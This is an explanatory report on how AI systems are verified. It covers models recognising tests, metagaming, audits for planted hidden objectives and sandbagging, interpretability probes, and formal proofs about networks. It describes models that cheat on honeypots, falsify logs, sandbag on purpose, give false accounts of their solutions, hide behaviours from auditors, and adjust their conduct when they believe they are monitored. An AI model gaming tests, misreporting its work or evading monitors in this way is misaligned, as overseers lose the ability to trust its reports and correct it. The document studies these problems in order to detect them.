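In 2025, Needham and colleagues showed nine leading models 1,000 transcripts from 61 datasets and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* reports the results on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On transcripts of agents' work, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.95 and two human reviewers scored 0.996. On transcripts of ordinary chats, the best models scored between 0.71 and 0.77, and the reviewers scored 0.81. The models' clues included formatting and artificial web pages, and some models named the benchmark a task came from.

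All the models answered "test" too often, in some cases because the question itself suggested a test. Such scores therefore measure what a model can detect when prompted, and may overstate how often it considers the possibility of a test unprompted.

Standard tests have since become very easy to recognise. When OpenAI's researchers asked a model whether it was being tested, it identified standard safety tests as tests 98.9% to 100% of the time, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*. Williams and colleagues found a far lower rate for their replays of real conversations, close to the rate for real traffic. This is expected, because everything the model reads in a replayed chat comes from a real user and an earlier model.

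When an agent's job is replayed, another model invents some of the tool results, a weakness that replays of chats don't have. OpenAI warns that inconsistencies in these results can reveal that the environment is artificial, and that an environment that convinces one generation of models may not convince the next.

*Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American models within a few months. The finding comes from the company Neo Research, and the models include Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro (Constantin, 2026, *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*).

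OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz concludes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that, unless OpenAI changes course, it is safe to assume future versions will always be aware that they are being tested. That is a lot to infer from two models, but it may be a sensible assumption when planning a test.

### Worse behaviour in tests than in real work

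Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how well six models respected warnings as agents in a test and in comparable situations from real work. All six did worse in the test, which is the opposite of the usual worry that a model behaves well in tests and badly elsewhere.

Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports how OpenAI's models behaved in a test and in real cases taken from anonymised records of Codex, the company's coding tool. The models respected warnings 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points less often in the test than in the real cases. Depending on the model, the reasoning mentioned being in a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs and in 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones.

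What a model thought the test was for seems to have mattered more than whether it noticed the test:

| What the model thought the test measured | Share of runs in which it respected the warning |
|---|---|
| Respecting warnings (correct) | 61.3% |
| Resisting malicious planted instructions (wrong) | 22.8% |
| All runs | 46.1% |

The tidying agent could make the same mistake. Suppose a note in the shared folder reads "Legal hold: do not delete anything here." If the agent thinks someone planted the note to test whether it obeys text in files, it will conclude that it should ignore the note.

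These percentages alone do not prove that the guess caused the behaviour, because the warnings may have been more confusing in the runs where a model misread the purpose. Hsu and Arnesen therefore varied what they told the models. Telling them only that they were being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling them the correct purpose raised the success rate substantially, and telling them a wrong one lowered it.

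So a belief about the purpose can change the result, but it may not explain the whole gap. The tests only approximately matched the real cases, and the warnings in the test may have been harder to interpret. Six models are also a small sample. Still, OpenAI points out that models that scored better in the test tended to do better in real work. A developer could therefore use it to choose between two models, but not to estimate how often either would ignore a real warning.

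Some models have said during real work that they suspected they were being tested. This is a problem in itself, because a model that mistakes a real job for a test may do things it would otherwise avoid. The Claude models that entered three organisations' systems in 2026 were told in their instructions that their surroundings were simulated, and an agent that reaches the same conclusion by itself could do similar damage.

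*Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* found a similar effect of perceived purpose in Qwen3-32B, a model with public weights, on the FORTRESS dataset. In its reasoning, the model sometimes treated a request as a test of its ability to follow instructions and sometimes as a test of its limits. It complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it treated the request as a test of ability. A verifier who records only whether a model detected the test would miss this difference.

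### Metagaming

A model may also adjust its behaviour to please or avoid an overseer without deciding whether it is in a test. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) calls this metagaming, and defines it as reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the scenario's story. The term comes from tabletop games, where it means using knowledge from outside the game to choose a move. If the tidying agent leaves a backup alone because a monitor might flag the deletion, it is metagaming, even if it knows the job is real. It might then delete the backup when it believes nobody is monitoring it.

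Schoen, of Apollo Research, and Nitishinskaya, of OpenAI, studied an early version of OpenAI's o3 during a stage of training that rewarded success at difficult tasks and came before any safety training. The model wrote that it was in an alignment test in 2% of such tests at the start of this stage and 20.6% at the end, although the training included no alignment tests. On tests of ability, the share stayed at zero, but broader metagaming increased on both kinds of test.

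In a scenario that tempts the model to falsify a log, metagaming became steadily more common while the length of the reasoning hardly changed, so longer reasoning does not fully explain the increase. The increase also depended on the consequences of the model's score. In another scenario, reasoning about the evaluation increased during training when the researchers told the model that a score above a certain threshold would block its deployment, but not when they said that a score below the threshold would block it.

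More metagaming did not mean better behaviour. In many scenarios, the rate of misaligned actions stayed high or increased. The effect of OpenAI's later training, which included alignment training, also varied a great deal:

| Scenario | Metagaming, before and after | Misaligned actions, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible coding task | 62.1% → 58.3% | not stated |
| Falsifying a log | 54.9% → 2.7% | 95.2% → 0.7% |
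| Underperforming on purpose | 23.5% → 54.5% | 1.7% → 10.8% |

The log scenario looks like a success, but Schoen and Nitishinskaya caution that the model may have learned either to behave well for the intended reasons or to stop writing down its reasoning about oversight. They did not yet have a way to tell which.

Metagaming also occurs in real use, though rarely. Reviewers confirmed it in about 0.01% of a sample of OpenAI's internal Codex conversations and 0.03% of a sample of ChatGPT replies. These rates are far below the 4.6% to 23.5% in Hsu and Arnesen's real cases, but they selected situations similar to a safety test and studied different models, so the figures don't necessarily conflict.

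### Claude Fable 5.2

In November 2026, an experiment on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 found the more familiar pattern, in which a model behaves better when told it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) used a honeypot, an environment that contains a tempting way to cheat. When peralice added the line "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." to the start of the prompt, Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%.

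Hsu and Arnesen found no significant effect from telling models that they were being evaluated, but this may be compatible with Peralice's result. Peralice's line also included what the benchmark measured, and telling models the purpose of the evaluation did change their behaviour in Hsu and Arnesen's experiment.

Across all of peralice's honeypots, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time, and the next most honest model, Claude Opus 5.5, about 30%. But Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task whose scoring had an accidental flaw. In some honeypot runs it gave a false account of its solution, which peralice at first mistook for a grading fault. Peralice tentatively concludes that Fable 5.2 lies and exploits weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5, and that its behaviour has changed only in situations it can recognise. If so, its low rate of cheating on honeypots would be a poor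 guide to its honesty elsewhere.

The evidence for this is thin. Peralice did the work in a couple of days, and the figures come from a single environment. Because such experiments are expensive, peralice tested only one change to the prompt, the added line. It had seemed the most informative of the changes in an earlier post. Peralice originally called the model "very, very paranoid" in the post's title, but withdrew this after a reader's comment.

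### Which way the result is wrong

If a system behaves better when it recognises a test, the test underestimates the risk. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reports that covert harmful behaviour increased when researchers removed models' awareness of the test and decreased when they added it. The ordinary test results for these models were therefore too favourable.

A test can also make a system look worse than it is, as Hsu and Arnesen's did. *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a more extreme case from Anthropic. Qi and colleagues trained a version of Claude on the worst training environments they could find, many of which rewarded cheating. The resulting model, "Hacker Opus", cheated on graded tasks but was no worse than the normal model elsewhere. For example, it refused to help with a terrorist plot. The researchers could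 get it to do such things when they told it that it would be graded and made the grader visible. A verifier who tested it only in obviously graded environments would have greatly overestimated its danger in ordinary use.

A model can also look safer by deliberately doing badly on tests of dangerous abilities, which researchers call sandbagging. Anthropic's 2026 Risk Report describes the possibility that a model might do this to improve its chances of deployment or to reduce monitoring, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. The company also thinks that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, since its ways of measuring awareness are imperfect. Models may also understand the monitoring around them better than researchers believe, which would make it harder to be confident that they cannot exploit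 its gaps.

A verifier cannot correct for a model's awareness of being tested by adding a fixed safety margin, because even the direction of the error depends on the model, the test and what the model infers about the test's purpose.

### How evaluators try to correct for it

One possible correction is to reweight the test results by how often the agent mentions a test in real use, as in stratified sampling. Suppose the tidying agent mentions a test in 70% of test runs and 10% of real ones. It makes a harmful deletion in 1% of the runs in which it mentions a test, and in 5% of the others. Its failure rate in the tests is 0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 5% = 2.2%, but the forecast for real use is 0.1 × 1% + 0.9 × 5% = 4.6%. This forecast assumes that the agent always mentions a test when it suspects one, and that the jobs that arouse its suspicion are otherwise like the rest.

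*Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations* surveys ways to reduce this awareness. Evaluators can make tests more like real use, developers can limit what models learn about tests during training, and researchers can suppress awareness inside the model.

Making tests more realistic is the most direct of these. Business Standard reports that Anthropic now builds some scenarios from real internal transcripts and runs them on realistic infrastructure. This may not be enough, since *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that awareness depended on whether the task was plausible, not on how realistic the scenario was. For the tidying agent, this suggests that a strange request could arouse more suspicion than a crude file listing. Awareness also disappeared, even in capable models, when the researchers removed instructions to reflect on its own thinking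 from the model's prompt. This change is easy, but it only helps if the deployed model will also run without those instructions.

Researchers usually suppress awareness by steering the model, which means altering its internal state as it runs. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* gives a reason for caution. If steering removes both the thought "this tests my ability" and the thought "this tests my limits", the net effect is hard to predict, because the two go with very different rates of compliance. The steered model also differs slightly from the one the company will deploy, so its failure rate may differ for reasons unrelated to awareness.

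Developers could train models not to reason about being tested, but Schoen and Nitishinskaya warn that this may only teach models to hide that reasoning. Models still write much of it down, so the two researchers are using the written reasoning to check other detection methods while it is still available.

Hsu and Arnesen say that OpenAI has begun to directly track the gap between how its models behave in tests and in real use. This would capture the tests' error whatever its cause, including a model's silent awareness of being tested, provided that monitoring of real use catches the failures. But it requires records of the model in real use, so before a release a developer can only look at the gaps for earlier models. Those may be a poor guide if the new model recognises tests that its predecessors took for real work. Anthropic intends to maintain other arguments for safety alongside its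 behavioural tests.

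## Reading the mechanism instead of running it

A verifier who has a system's weights can look for the reasons behind its behaviour, not only observe it. If the file-tidying agent deletes a log of its own mistake, the verifier cannot tell from the run alone whether the agent was clearing clutter or removing evidence. The computation behind the deletion may differ between the two cases, and interpretability researchers try to find that difference in the network.

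### Probes, dictionaries and interventions

A probe, as in Ashok and May's experiments, computes a weighted sum of the numbers in a model's internal state. To use one on the deleted log, the verifier would first train it on states labelled "concealing something" and "not concealing anything". For the 70-billion-parameter model in the earlier examples, which has a width of 8,192, a probe on one layer takes about 16,000 FLOP per token, roughly a ten-millionth of what the model takes. A probe can show that the internal state contains some information, but not that the model uses it.

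A feature dictionary lets the verifier examine a model's internal states without deciding beforehand what to look for. Researchers train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite each internal state as a sum of a few entries from a long list, the dictionary. They hope that each entry, or feature, stands for something a person can name, such as "backup files" or "getting caught". With a million entries, finding the active ones at a single layer takes about 1.6 × 10^10 FLOP per token, or 12% of the model's own computation. Doing this at all 80 layers takes more than nine times as much computation as the run itself. Somebody also has to train the dictionary and work out what its entries mean.

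Causal interventions test whether the model uses what a probe or dictionary has found. The verifier changes the internal state partway through a run and checks how the output changes. For example, if the agent still deletes the log after the verifier has removed every trace of "this file records my mistake", concealment was probably not the reason. Each intervention requires recomputing the run from the point of the change. Testing all 80 layers at each of 1,000 tokens would take 80,000 partial reruns, so researchers usually use other evidence to choose where to intervene.

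All three methods read or alter a run, so their cost comes on top of the cost of emulation.

### Looking for a planted objective

Researchers test such tools with blind audits, in which one group trains a model to have a hidden objective and another group tries to discover it. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in how its training scored answers and to conceal that it did so. Three of the four teams found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). But one model and four teams are too few to compare tools.

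Sheshadri and colleagues therefore built 56 models and replaced the human teams with an AI agent. Each model was a version of Llama 3.3 70B with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or encouraging users to become emotionally attached. Some learned the behaviour from example conversations and others from documents describing it. The researchers then trained every model not to admit to its behaviour. The milder method trained the model on answers that did not reveal the behaviour, and the stronger one also penalised answers that did.

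The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with the model and in most conditions had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to name ten possible behaviours, and it succeeded if any was right. It investigated each model 16 times with each tool.

| Extra tool | Share of audits that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| None (chat only) | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with a helper model writing varied prompts | 58.0% |
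| Writing the user's side of the conversation, with the same help | 53.2% |
| Supplying the start of the model's answer, with the same help | 51.6% |
| Summaries of invented test scenarios from Petri | 30.9% |
| Steering the internal state towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools don't look inside the model. Tools that did look inside raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and had the milder concealment training. They lowered it by three to four percentage points on models with the stronger concealment training.

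Inspection was most useful when it gave the investigator a topic to ask about. One behaviour was scepticism towards regulating AI, which the models showed only when discussing specific legislation. With chat alone, the investigator found it in one of 16 audits of a document-trained model. Entries in a feature dictionary about AI governance and criticism of government led the investigator to ask about AI policy, and it then succeeded in 8 of 16. With an activation oracle, a language model trained to describe another model's internal states in words, it succeeded in 14. This is about as close as the benchmark comes to reading an intention from a network, but two of the tools that don't look inside the model did slightly better, with 15 successes each.

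With other models, the investigator had the evidence but did not understand it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the answers that would pass the tests. The dictionary included features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable investigators may use such evidence better. Haiku 4.5 is a small model, so its results may understate what the tools can do.

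The planted behaviours may also be unusually easy to find. The researchers instilled each one through narrow training, and earlier work they cite shows that such training changes a small, readable part of a model's internal states. An objective that developed gradually during ordinary training could be more spread out.

### Telling guilty models from innocent ones

Every model in AuditBench has something to find, so the benchmark doesn't measure how often an investigator reports a fault in a model that has none. A company choosing an agent would care about this, because a check that flags every agent is useless. The honesty steering suggests that false positives are a real problem, since steered models often produced confessions to faults they did not have.

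*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes an audit at the UK AI Security Institute for which a red team prepared five models. Three were benign, and two sandbagged on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. The red team also gave models odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to mislead the blue team investigating them. The blue team had 160 person-hours to study transcripts, try prompts and use probes that other researchers had designed to detect deception.

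The blue team classified one of the five models correctly. It missed one of the two sandbaggers and wrongly flagged all three benign models. In a second phase, with 80 more person-hours and permission to train the models, it classified two correctly, slightly below the 2.5 expected from random guessing.

The probes were more informative than the transcripts. On one sandbagger, they correctly indicated deception on many tests. But the planted habits also triggered them on benign models, and the blue team had no reliable way to tell these false alarms from real deception. Taylor and colleagues later tried feature dictionaries and other methods, already knowing the answers. Some methods looked promising, but the researchers found no strong evidence that the blue team would have won by using them.

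Training the models was the most effective method. One correct demonstration of a test question restored every sandbagger's full performance. The training sometimes improved benign models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. A developer can therefore remove this kind of underperformance without finding out which models had it. The method works on tests with clear right answers, but it would be much harder to apply to an agent that wipes backups in circumstances nobody has identified.

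Five models and a single blue team are too few to estimate an error rate. The red team also trained the sandbagging into its models, so they did not have to reason about it in writing. A model that chose to underperform without such training might be easier to catch, because it might write down its reasons, or harder, because it might adapt to the investigation.

### Why finding nothing proves little

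These audits support the view that interpretability alone will not reliably expose deception. One reason is that a deception probe is trained on lies that researchers asked for or planted. The verifier has no confirmed examples of the kind that matters most, a capable model deceiving people for its own reasons. If the probe detects nothing, the model may be honest, or its deception may not resemble the training examples.

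Deception may also be spread across many neurons. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal account by a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes someone who reasons that a single neuron cannot be deceptive and so checks the neurons one at a time. Each will look harmless, because any deception lies in how they work together.

A more basic difficulty is that there is no agreed measure of how much a partial explanation leaves out. If a model completes 30,000 test runs without a failure, the rule of three gives an upper bound on its failure rate, though only for inputs like those tested. A verifier who examines 30,000 features and finds nothing alarming has no comparable bound. ARC's main research programme aims to derive one from the weights.

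### The matching sampling principle

ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives a simple example of how understanding a system can replace testing. In the example, an output is catastrophic only if three conditions all hold, and each holds once in a million runs. If the conditions are independent, the chance of a catastrophe is (10^-6)³ = 10^-18. Estimating that chance by running the system until a catastrophe occurs would take about 10^18 runs. Estimating the probability of each condition separately takes about three million runs in total.

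This approach depends on independence. Engineers who proposed letting three versions of a program vote assumed that each would fail independently, but the versions turned out to fail together. ARC wants to use the network's structure to establish independence instead of assuming it.

The matching sampling principle is a conjecture that this can always work at least as well as testing. Let M(x) be a score for the model's behaviour on input x, such as 1 for a catastrophe and 0 otherwise. A tester who runs 1/ε² random inputs and averages the scores gets an expected squared error of

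ε² × Var[M(x)].

The principle is that for every kind of network there is an algorithm that reads the weights and an explanation of their structure, takes no more time than those runs (up to a constant factor), and has no larger error. The explanation may be about as long as the weights, and people need not be able to understand it. Because an explanation could just state the answer to a single question, ARC requires the algorithm to answer a family of questions and measures its average error on questions chosen at random from that family.

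The algorithm must also be "mechanistic", a word ARC has not formally defined. Roughly, this means the algorithm can never assume that behaviour it hasn't examined resembles behaviour it has. Suppose a model has 2^n possible inputs, a first analysis of its structure suggests an average score of 0, and 100 trial inputs all score 1. A tester would estimate the average at 1. A mechanistic algorithm would estimate it at 100/2^n, because its analysis gives no reason to expect the other inputs to score like those 100. This helps with a system that behaves well whenever it is observed, because good test results are not treated as evidence about untested inputs. *Low probability estimation*, a talk about this work, presents the principle as a possible formal definition of mechanistic interpretability.

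Somebody still has to find the explanation. ARC hopes an algorithm could build it by following the training process, in about the time that training takes. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, that would take another 10^25 FLOP, enough to run nearly 500 million tidying jobs. If none showed a failure, those jobs would bound the failure rate at about 6 in a billion. The explanation would therefore be worth computing for the agent mainly for failures that are even rarer, or that no test input can trigger.

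### Estimating an output that nobody has seen

A very small network shows how to calculate the chance of a rare output without running it. The network takes 100 independent random numbers from a standard normal distribution, replaces the negative ones with zero, and outputs a tenth of the sum. The rare output here is any value above 7.

After the replacement, each number has a mean of 0.399 (1/√(2π)) and a variance of 0.341 (1/2 − 1/(2π)). The output therefore has a mean of 3.99 and a standard deviation of 0.584, so 7 is about 5.2 standard deviations above the mean. If the output followed a bell curve, it would exceed 7 about once in 8 million runs.

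This estimate is too low, because the replaced numbers are lopsided. Half are zero and the rest stretch upwards. Cumulants are a series of statistics that describe such departures from a bell curve. The first two are the mean and the variance, the third measures lopsidedness, and the fourth measures how heavy the tails are. On an exact bell curve, the third and all later ones are zero. Each further cumulant improves the estimate:

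| Cumulants used | Estimated chance that the output exceeds 7 |
|---|---|
| First two | 1.3 × 10^-7 |
| First three | 5.9 × 10^-7 |
| First four | 1.3 × 10^-6 |
| Nearly exact calculation | 1.8 × 10^-6 |

With four cumulants, the estimate is within 30% of the correct value. A tester would need more than half a million runs on average to see the output once.

Because neurons in a network depend on one another, the algorithm has to track how pairs of them vary together, then triples, and so on. Larger networks have more of these combinations to track. A layer of 256 neurons has about 65,000 ordered pairs and 17 million ordered triples.

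### Results on random networks

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) did this in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. They studied multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), plain networks that alternate between multiplying by weights and applying a simple function to each neuron. The weights were random, as they are before training. The algorithm starts with the cumulants of the input, calculates those of each layer from the layer before, and obtains the mean of the output without ever running the network on an input.

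For a network of width n and fixed depth, sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε² to reach a squared error of about ε². Wu and colleagues proved that their best algorithm takes time proportional to only n/ε² when ε² is at most about 1/n². Their proof covers networks whose activation function is a polynomial. In experiments, they used the more common activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero, and checked the estimates against 17 billion sampled runs. At width 256, the algorithm needed about a thousandth as much computation as sampling for networks with two hidden layers, and between a hundredth and a tenth as much for networks with four. For networks with eight, the most detailed version of the algorithm did worse than sampling.

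The advantage was greatest for rare events. The algorithm was given about as much computation as 5,695 sampled runs to estimate how often an output would exceed a threshold. Sampling that many runs is useless for events much rarer than one in 5,695, because it will usually find none. The algorithm's error was under 30% for events a hundred times rarer than that, and it beat every alternative tested until the events were nearly 10,000 times rarer.

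These savings are in FLOP. The algorithm often takes longer to run than sampling because nobody has optimised the software. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* extends the approach to other random problems, such as counting the solutions of random logical formulas. Its estimates roughly matched or beat sampling, except for the permanent, a quantity calculated from random matrices, where they were further behind.

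A random network has learned nothing, so it has no intentions to find. Wu and colleagues see it as a starting point because every trained network was random before training.

### Proofs about very small models

Understanding how a trained network works has so far made its behaviour easier to verify only in tiny models. In 2024, Jason Gross and colleagues studied this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, using small language-model-style networks trained to pick the largest of a few numbers. One way to prove such a model's accuracy is to run it on every input, which takes 64^4, or about 17 million, runs for four numbers from 0 to 63. Someone who knows that the model finds the largest number and copies it to the output can check those two steps separately, which takes far fewer cases.

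Gross and colleagues compared 102 ways of constructing such proofs. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the model, and a more faithful understanding gave a tighter guarantee. Proof length can therefore be used to measure how well somebody understands a network. The main obstacle was that trained weights only roughly follow any simple description. A proof has to allow for all the small deviations pushing in the worst direction at once, so the guarantee weakens quickly as they accumulate. ARC's estimates come without a guarantee and treat the leftover deviations as random, which means the deviations mostly cancel out.

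ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of trained models with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, published as a challenge to interpretability researchers. One family has to find the position of the second-largest number in a list. The smallest model that ARC discusses has 10 parameters and receives only two numbers, x₀ and x₁, so it has to pick the smaller. Its choice depends on the sign of

a₀x₀ − a₁x₁,

where the positive coefficients a₀ and a₁ take different values in six wedge-shaped regions of the plane. In four regions, the relative size of the coefficients guarantees a correct answer. In the other two, the coefficients should be equal but differ by about one part in 2,048. The model is therefore wrong only in two thin slivers next to the line x₀ = x₁. Together these cover about 1/(2π × 2,048) of the plane, or one part in 13,000, which is very close to the measured error rate. Measuring it by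 sampling would take tens of thousands of runs.

The next model has 32 parameters and is right 98.5% of the time. ARC's researchers roughly matched the efficiency of sampling by using approximate symmetries in the weights, and they think they more or less fully understand the model.

The researchers failed with the 432-parameter model, which has 16 neurons, handles ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. They worked out what five of the neurons do, including one that tracks the largest number up to the previous step, and learned enough to build a better network by hand, with 99% accuracy. But most of the other eleven neurons are densely connected, the approximation errors grow, and checking every region is impossible because the number of regions grows exponentially with depth. ARC says that matching sampling on this model would be a major research breakthrough, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro has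 nearly four billion times as many parameters.

### What ARC says is missing

ARC eventually wants to estimate how often a powerful model would cause a catastrophe, and then to train the model until the estimate is acceptably low. ARC's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* acknowledges that even the work on random networks is incomplete, because the methods break down as networks get deeper. Entrants in the challenge try to produce better estimates for random networks with eight hidden layers, and later rounds will offer at least $100,000 in prizes.

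The bigger gap is in handling trained networks. The present algorithm assumes that only the first few cumulants matter. According to ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, training can make particular later cumulants much more important, so the algorithm would need advice on which to track, updated at every training step. Nobody has an algorithm that produces this advice. On the general problem of identifying structure, the Mike's-Eye account says that "we don't have a single non-trivial problem of this type we fully understand", and that continued failure on simple examples would be "a huge red flag".

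An estimate also needs a description of the inputs, and no one can deduce from the weights what people will ask. ARC's researcher is willing to learn this from samples because the world's data hasn't been shaped to look good to people, as the model has been by training. He makes an exception for deliberately poisoned data. Malicious instructions in a shared folder raise a similar problem because someone chose that input to cause harm.

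The estimate also needs a mathematical definition of a catastrophe. Alfonseca and colleagues could assume one for their theorem, but ARC would have to write one down, and its researcher considers this the most neglected part of the programme. A related aim is to detect when a good result comes about for the wrong reasons, as when an agent's report looks clean because the agent deleted the log. This would come closest to checking an intention, but the researcher says he can't even begin to explain how it would work.

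### Behaviour that inspection cannot reach

A verifier who has only the finished weights may never overcome some of this difficulty because, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some models can have behaviour that no efficient inspection reveals. Like the undecidability theorems, this result shows that such models can exist, but not whether a given model is one of them.

Ordinary training probably doesn't produce perfect concealment, because it adjusts weights to improve performance and nothing in that process particularly favours scrambling them. Researchers have found readable traces in models with planted behaviours, though this doesn't show how much remains unseen in other models. Analysis can also fail to explain behaviour that isn't cryptographically hidden. Nobody tried to hide anything in the 432-parameter model, and its workings are still mostly unexplained.

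Deliberate concealment is a more serious concern. An insider or attacker who can alter a model could make it resist inspection. More speculatively, an AI that helps train its successor might do the same. Better probes and dictionaries may never be enough against such an adversary.

ARC proposes recording each piece of structure as training adds it to the weights. Its researcher thinks that cryptography makes it infeasible to recover everything a model has learned by examining only the finished weights, but that an observer of the training probably could. If he is right, a developer could check the model during training, using an amount of computation comparable to the training itself. An outsider who downloads published weights could not do this unless the developer also supplied the training record and a way to confirm that it was genuine.

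## Proving limited properties of limited systems

A verifier who cannot explain a whole network may still be able to prove one thing about it. Restricted verification means proving a limited property of a limited system or output, instead of certifying all behaviour. The proof that the file-tidying agent's wrapper never deletes payroll files holds for every request, and writing it did not require understanding the model's 1.6 trillion parameters. A verifier can restrict the system by choosing a network or program small enough to analyse, or restrict the property, for example by asking only whether the agent ever deletes anything outside a scratch folder. A company can also restrict the outputs it accepts by refusing any program that arrives without a proof.

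Researchers can prove such properties of neural networks too, though only of networks far smaller than a frontier language model.

### How a proof covers every input

Suppose the agent uses a tiny network to decide which files to delete. The network receives two numbers for each file. The first, x₁, is the number of years since anyone opened it, and the second, x₂, is the share of its contents that also appears in another file. Each of the network's two neurons calculates a weighted sum and replaces a negative result with zero, an operation called ReLU:

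h₁ = max(0, 2x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

The file's score is h₁ + h₂, and the wrapper deletes any file that scores above 2.5. These weights came from training, so they needn't look sensible. The verifier tries to prove that the agent never deletes a file that somebody opened within the past year. For such files, x₁ and x₂ can each be anything from 0 to 1, so there are infinitely many combinations.

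Interval bound propagation covers them all by calculating with ranges instead of single numbers:

1. 2x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 2, so h₁ lies between 0 and 2.
2. x₁ + x₂ − 1 lies between −1 and 1, so h₂ lies between 0 and 1.
3. The score therefore lies between 0 and 3.

The bound of 3 is correct for every such file, but it exceeds 2.5, so it doesn't yet show whether the property holds. The bound is loose because h₁ can reach 2 only if x₂ is 0 and h₂ can reach 1 only if x₂ is 1, and no file meets both conditions.

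Splitting the range of x₂ in half solves the problem. If x₂ is at most 0.5, then h₁ is at most 2 and h₂ at most 0.5. If x₂ is at least 0.5, then h₁ is at most 1.5 and h₂ at most 1. The score is at most 2.5 in both halves, so the wrapper never deletes a file from the past year. The verifier has proved this with a few additions, without running the network.

A more exact method checks each combination of neurons being on (positive) or off (zero). With both neurons on, the score is 3x₁ − 1, which is at most 2. With only the first on, it is 2x₁ − x₂, also at most 2. With only the second on, it is at most 1, and with both off, it is 0. The highest possible score is therefore exactly 2. Two neurons required four cases, and n neurons can require 2^n, which is about 10^90 for 300 neurons.

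### How hard the proofs can get

In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether a ReLU network has an input that violates a simple property, such as a limit on its output. Running the network on such an input confirms the violation. But every known method for finding a violation, or showing that none exists, takes exponential time on the hardest networks.

Transformers, the type of network behind language models, can be harder still to verify. In *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025) studied a simplified kind with unique hard attention, in which each position in the text takes information from only one other position, the one with the highest score. They considered the problem of deciding whether such a transformer accepts at least one input, of any length. For a verifier, "accepts" might mean "responds with a forbidden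 command". They proved that this problem is EXPSPACE-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with an exponential amount of memory. Under standard assumptions, every algorithm for it takes doubly exponential time in the worst case.

Their proof relies on the fact that a small transformer can check a very long record of another computation. The record lists the contents of all of a computer's memory cells at each step, each with its address in binary. To check an entry, the transformer attends to the most recent earlier entry with the same address. Addresses of N bits allow 2^N cells, and a program that uses those cells to count in binary runs for at least 2^(2^N) steps. With N = 10, that is over 10^308 steps. The transformer accepts only a complete record of the run, so its shortest accepted input is at least that long.

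No such input would fit into a context of a million tokens. If the verifier considers only inputs up to a fixed length that the model can process, anyone can confirm a violation by running the model, as in the problem Katz and colleagues studied. Verification may still be infeasible in practice, but the EXPSPACE result doesn't apply to it.

Real transformers also spread their attention over many positions, whereas hard attention selects only one. *Masked Hard-Attention Transformers Recognize Exactly the Star-Free Languages* (2023) defends this simplification on the grounds that real transformers often focus on very few positions and in practice fail to learn one of the tasks hard attention cannot do, telling whether a string contains an odd or even number of ones. Bergsträßer and colleagues leave open how far their compactness results carry over to ordinary attention with fixed precision.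 They suggest looking for kinds of transformer that cannot encode such large counters, since these might be easier to verify.

They also proved that deciding whether two of these transformers accept the same inputs is EXPSPACE-complete. This matters to a verifier who wants to save computation by testing a compressed version of a model. A copy with the same weights is exact by construction, but if the weights differ, no efficient general method can prove that the two always agree.

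### Agarwal's two theorems

*No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026) applies results of this kind to alignment, defined as a score for a system's behaviour over all its possible inputs. The first theorem is that verification that approves every aligned system and no others is NP-hard for ReLU networks and, by Rice's theorem, undecidable for architectures that can run any program. Agarwal notes that deployed language models have fixed context windows and finite precision, so only the NP-hardness applies to them.

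The second theorem is that a polynomial-time verifier that never approves a misaligned system must reject some aligned ones. Agarwal's example is a system that receives a number x between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if x exceeds a threshold θ. It counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. Two systems with thresholds of 0.04 and 0.06 give the same output except when x lies between those values, so a verifier that tries a limited number of inputs may miss the difference.

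But a verifier who can read θ in the program only has to compare it with 0.05. The proof assumes that the verifier can learn about the system only by trying inputs, although Agarwal's own definition gives the verifier the whole system. The argument is sound for testing, and is similar to the earlier argument about inputs that no tester can produce. It doesn't limit proofs that work from the weights, such as the interval calculation above.

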